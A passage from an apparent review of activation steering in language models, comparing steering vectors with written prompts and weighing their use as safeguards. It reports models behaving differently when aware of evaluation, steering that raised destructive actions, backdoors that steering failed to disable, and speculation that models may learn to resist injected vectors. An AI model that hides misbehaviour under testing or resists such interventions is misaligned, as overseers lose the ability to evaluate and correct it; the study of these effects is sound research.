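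Asking the model about its own behaviour is a weaker check. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models with behaviour vectors and found that largely separate directions control what a model reports about its risk-taking and how it acts. A vector could therefore make a model more reckless without changing its answers to a questionnaire.

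### Compared with a written instruction

The simplest alternative to a vector is a sentence in the prompt, which anyone can read. The main comparison comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, who steered two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept ($C$), for relevance to the user's instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

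$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a reply full of bridges that ignores the question scores zero. Averaged over both models and two layers in each, prompting scored 0.894. ReFT-r1, the best method that adds a single vector, scored 0.543, and the mean difference, the usual way to compute a behaviour vector, scored 0.239. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split hidden states into many separate features, scored 0.165.

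Later work has changed this ranking. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), choosing features by their effect on the output nearly triples the score of sparse autoencoders. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) narrowed the gap to prompting with a better training objective, RePS. In May 2026, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, overtook prompting. They compared a model's hidden states with and without a steering prompt and found that the prompt pushes hard at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary behaviour vector pushes equally at all of them. Their method learns where to push:

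$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\max(0,\ w \cdot h + b)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the direction, and $w$ and $b$ set the size of the push at each token from the hidden state $h$. The version that acts at every layer, A-PSR, now has one of the best AxBench scores. These are the scores at layer 20, or for the whole model where a method isn't tied to one layer:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
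| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Single vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Written instruction | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Whether injection or prompting works better depends on what the test measures. On instructions about format, A-PSR reached at most 71.9% accuracy in the 9B model, compared with 85.7% for prompting. Some of those instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a vector for "sections" can't supply. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) reported a method that beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested, but prompting did better on AxBench.

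AxBench also covers only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. Yang and colleagues added tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, refusal and truthfulness. On both Gemma models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. The next table shows part of this trade-off in the 2B model. The changes are in points on the 0–2 scales, and the last column shows how much of the overall gain remained in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

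| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR expresses more of the concept than the written instruction does but gives less relevant output, so choosing between them involves a trade-off. The mean difference does worse than the written instruction in every column. This matters for the evidence in earlier sections, much of which comes from mean-difference vectors.

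None of the methods in these tables is a function vector or task vector, and AxBench mostly tests topics, not tasks. For antonyms, a fair comparison would be with the prompt "Give the opposite of each word" or a few examples. Prompts take up space in every request, and the AxBench-style prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) averaged 93 tokens. For most products, that small amount of space is worth using for an instruction that a reviewer can read and correct.

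### How Anthropic has used steering

The clearest public examples of a developer steering its own commercial models come from Anthropic, which used behaviour vectors or similar directions rather than task representations.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that the model had grown more aware of evaluations during training, and that the researchers steered along sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%. This is a good use of steering, because even a rough intervention can reveal that a perfect score was misleading. The exact figure is harder to interpret, since steering itself could cause some of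 the bad behaviour. Only comparison with control vectors can separate that effect from the effect of suppressing test awareness.

*White-Box Interpretability*, which summarises part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, also reports a surprising side effect: steering towards positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, while steering towards negative emotions made it take fewer. A developer who wanted a more cheerful assistant would not think to test whether steering had made it more destructive.

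Anthropic also announced steering as a safeguard in a public product. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to limit the model's help with developing competing frontier models through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Users would not see when this happened. Anthropic wrote that the measures would not affect the vast majority of coding work.

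The steering in this plan was meant to reduce the model's ability. The risk was that it could also affect wrongly flagged requests, and those users would have received worse answers with no way of knowing why. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic dropped the hidden version within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction, and that flagged requests then went visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The June 11 changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also refers to an "initial version" of these safeguards. The episode is evidence that a developer considered steering practical enough to deploy, but it provides little information about how well the steering worked.

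### The case for limited use

The best argument for injection is that it can improve accuracy when added to a written instruction. Combining a single-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method with a prompt raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on format instructions from 85.7% to 93.1%, while coherence hardly changed, going from 94.8 to 94.6 out of 100. Smaller models gained more accuracy but sometimes lost coherence.

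Prompts are not a perfectly safe baseline either. A user can try to persuade a model to ignore its instructions, and text from a web page or document can insert new ones. An injected vector isn't part of the text, so an attacker has no written instruction to contradict.

Testing may also be manageable if the use is narrow. In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024), an otherwise critical review, Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that vectors that work in one setting tend to work in others, so testing a vector in a few contexts may be enough to show whether it is useful. They suggest that steering may suit specific purposes, such as refusal.

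These arguments support using injection when the developer knows what the inputs will look like, mistakes are easy to correct, and prompting alone hasn't worked well enough. A tool that replaces each word in a list with its opposite could qualify if it runs only on word lists, but a general assistant that always applies the same vector could not, because its developer can't know what inputs it will receive.

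### The case against reliance

Relying on a vector for safety means trusting it on untested inputs, and the evidence that it works on them is poor. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction built from six questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking at least one model. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't know the trigger.

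Multiple-choice tests also missed damage to the models' written answers, so a developer relying on them could have broken a model without noticing. Raj found the same weakness with behaviour vectors, but this setting is much closer to a real safety problem.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that language models will learn to recognise and resist the effects of an injected vector, as a person can with a drug. This is speculation, but a safeguard meant to last would need retesting on every new model anyway.

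Every safeguard has gaps, so an imperfect vector can still be worth adding if it does no harm. But behaviour vectors have weakened refusal, and function vectors have not been tested for this effect, so adding either kind could make a model less safe. Before using a vector, a developer should show that the other safeguards still work while it is switched on and would be sufficient if it failed.
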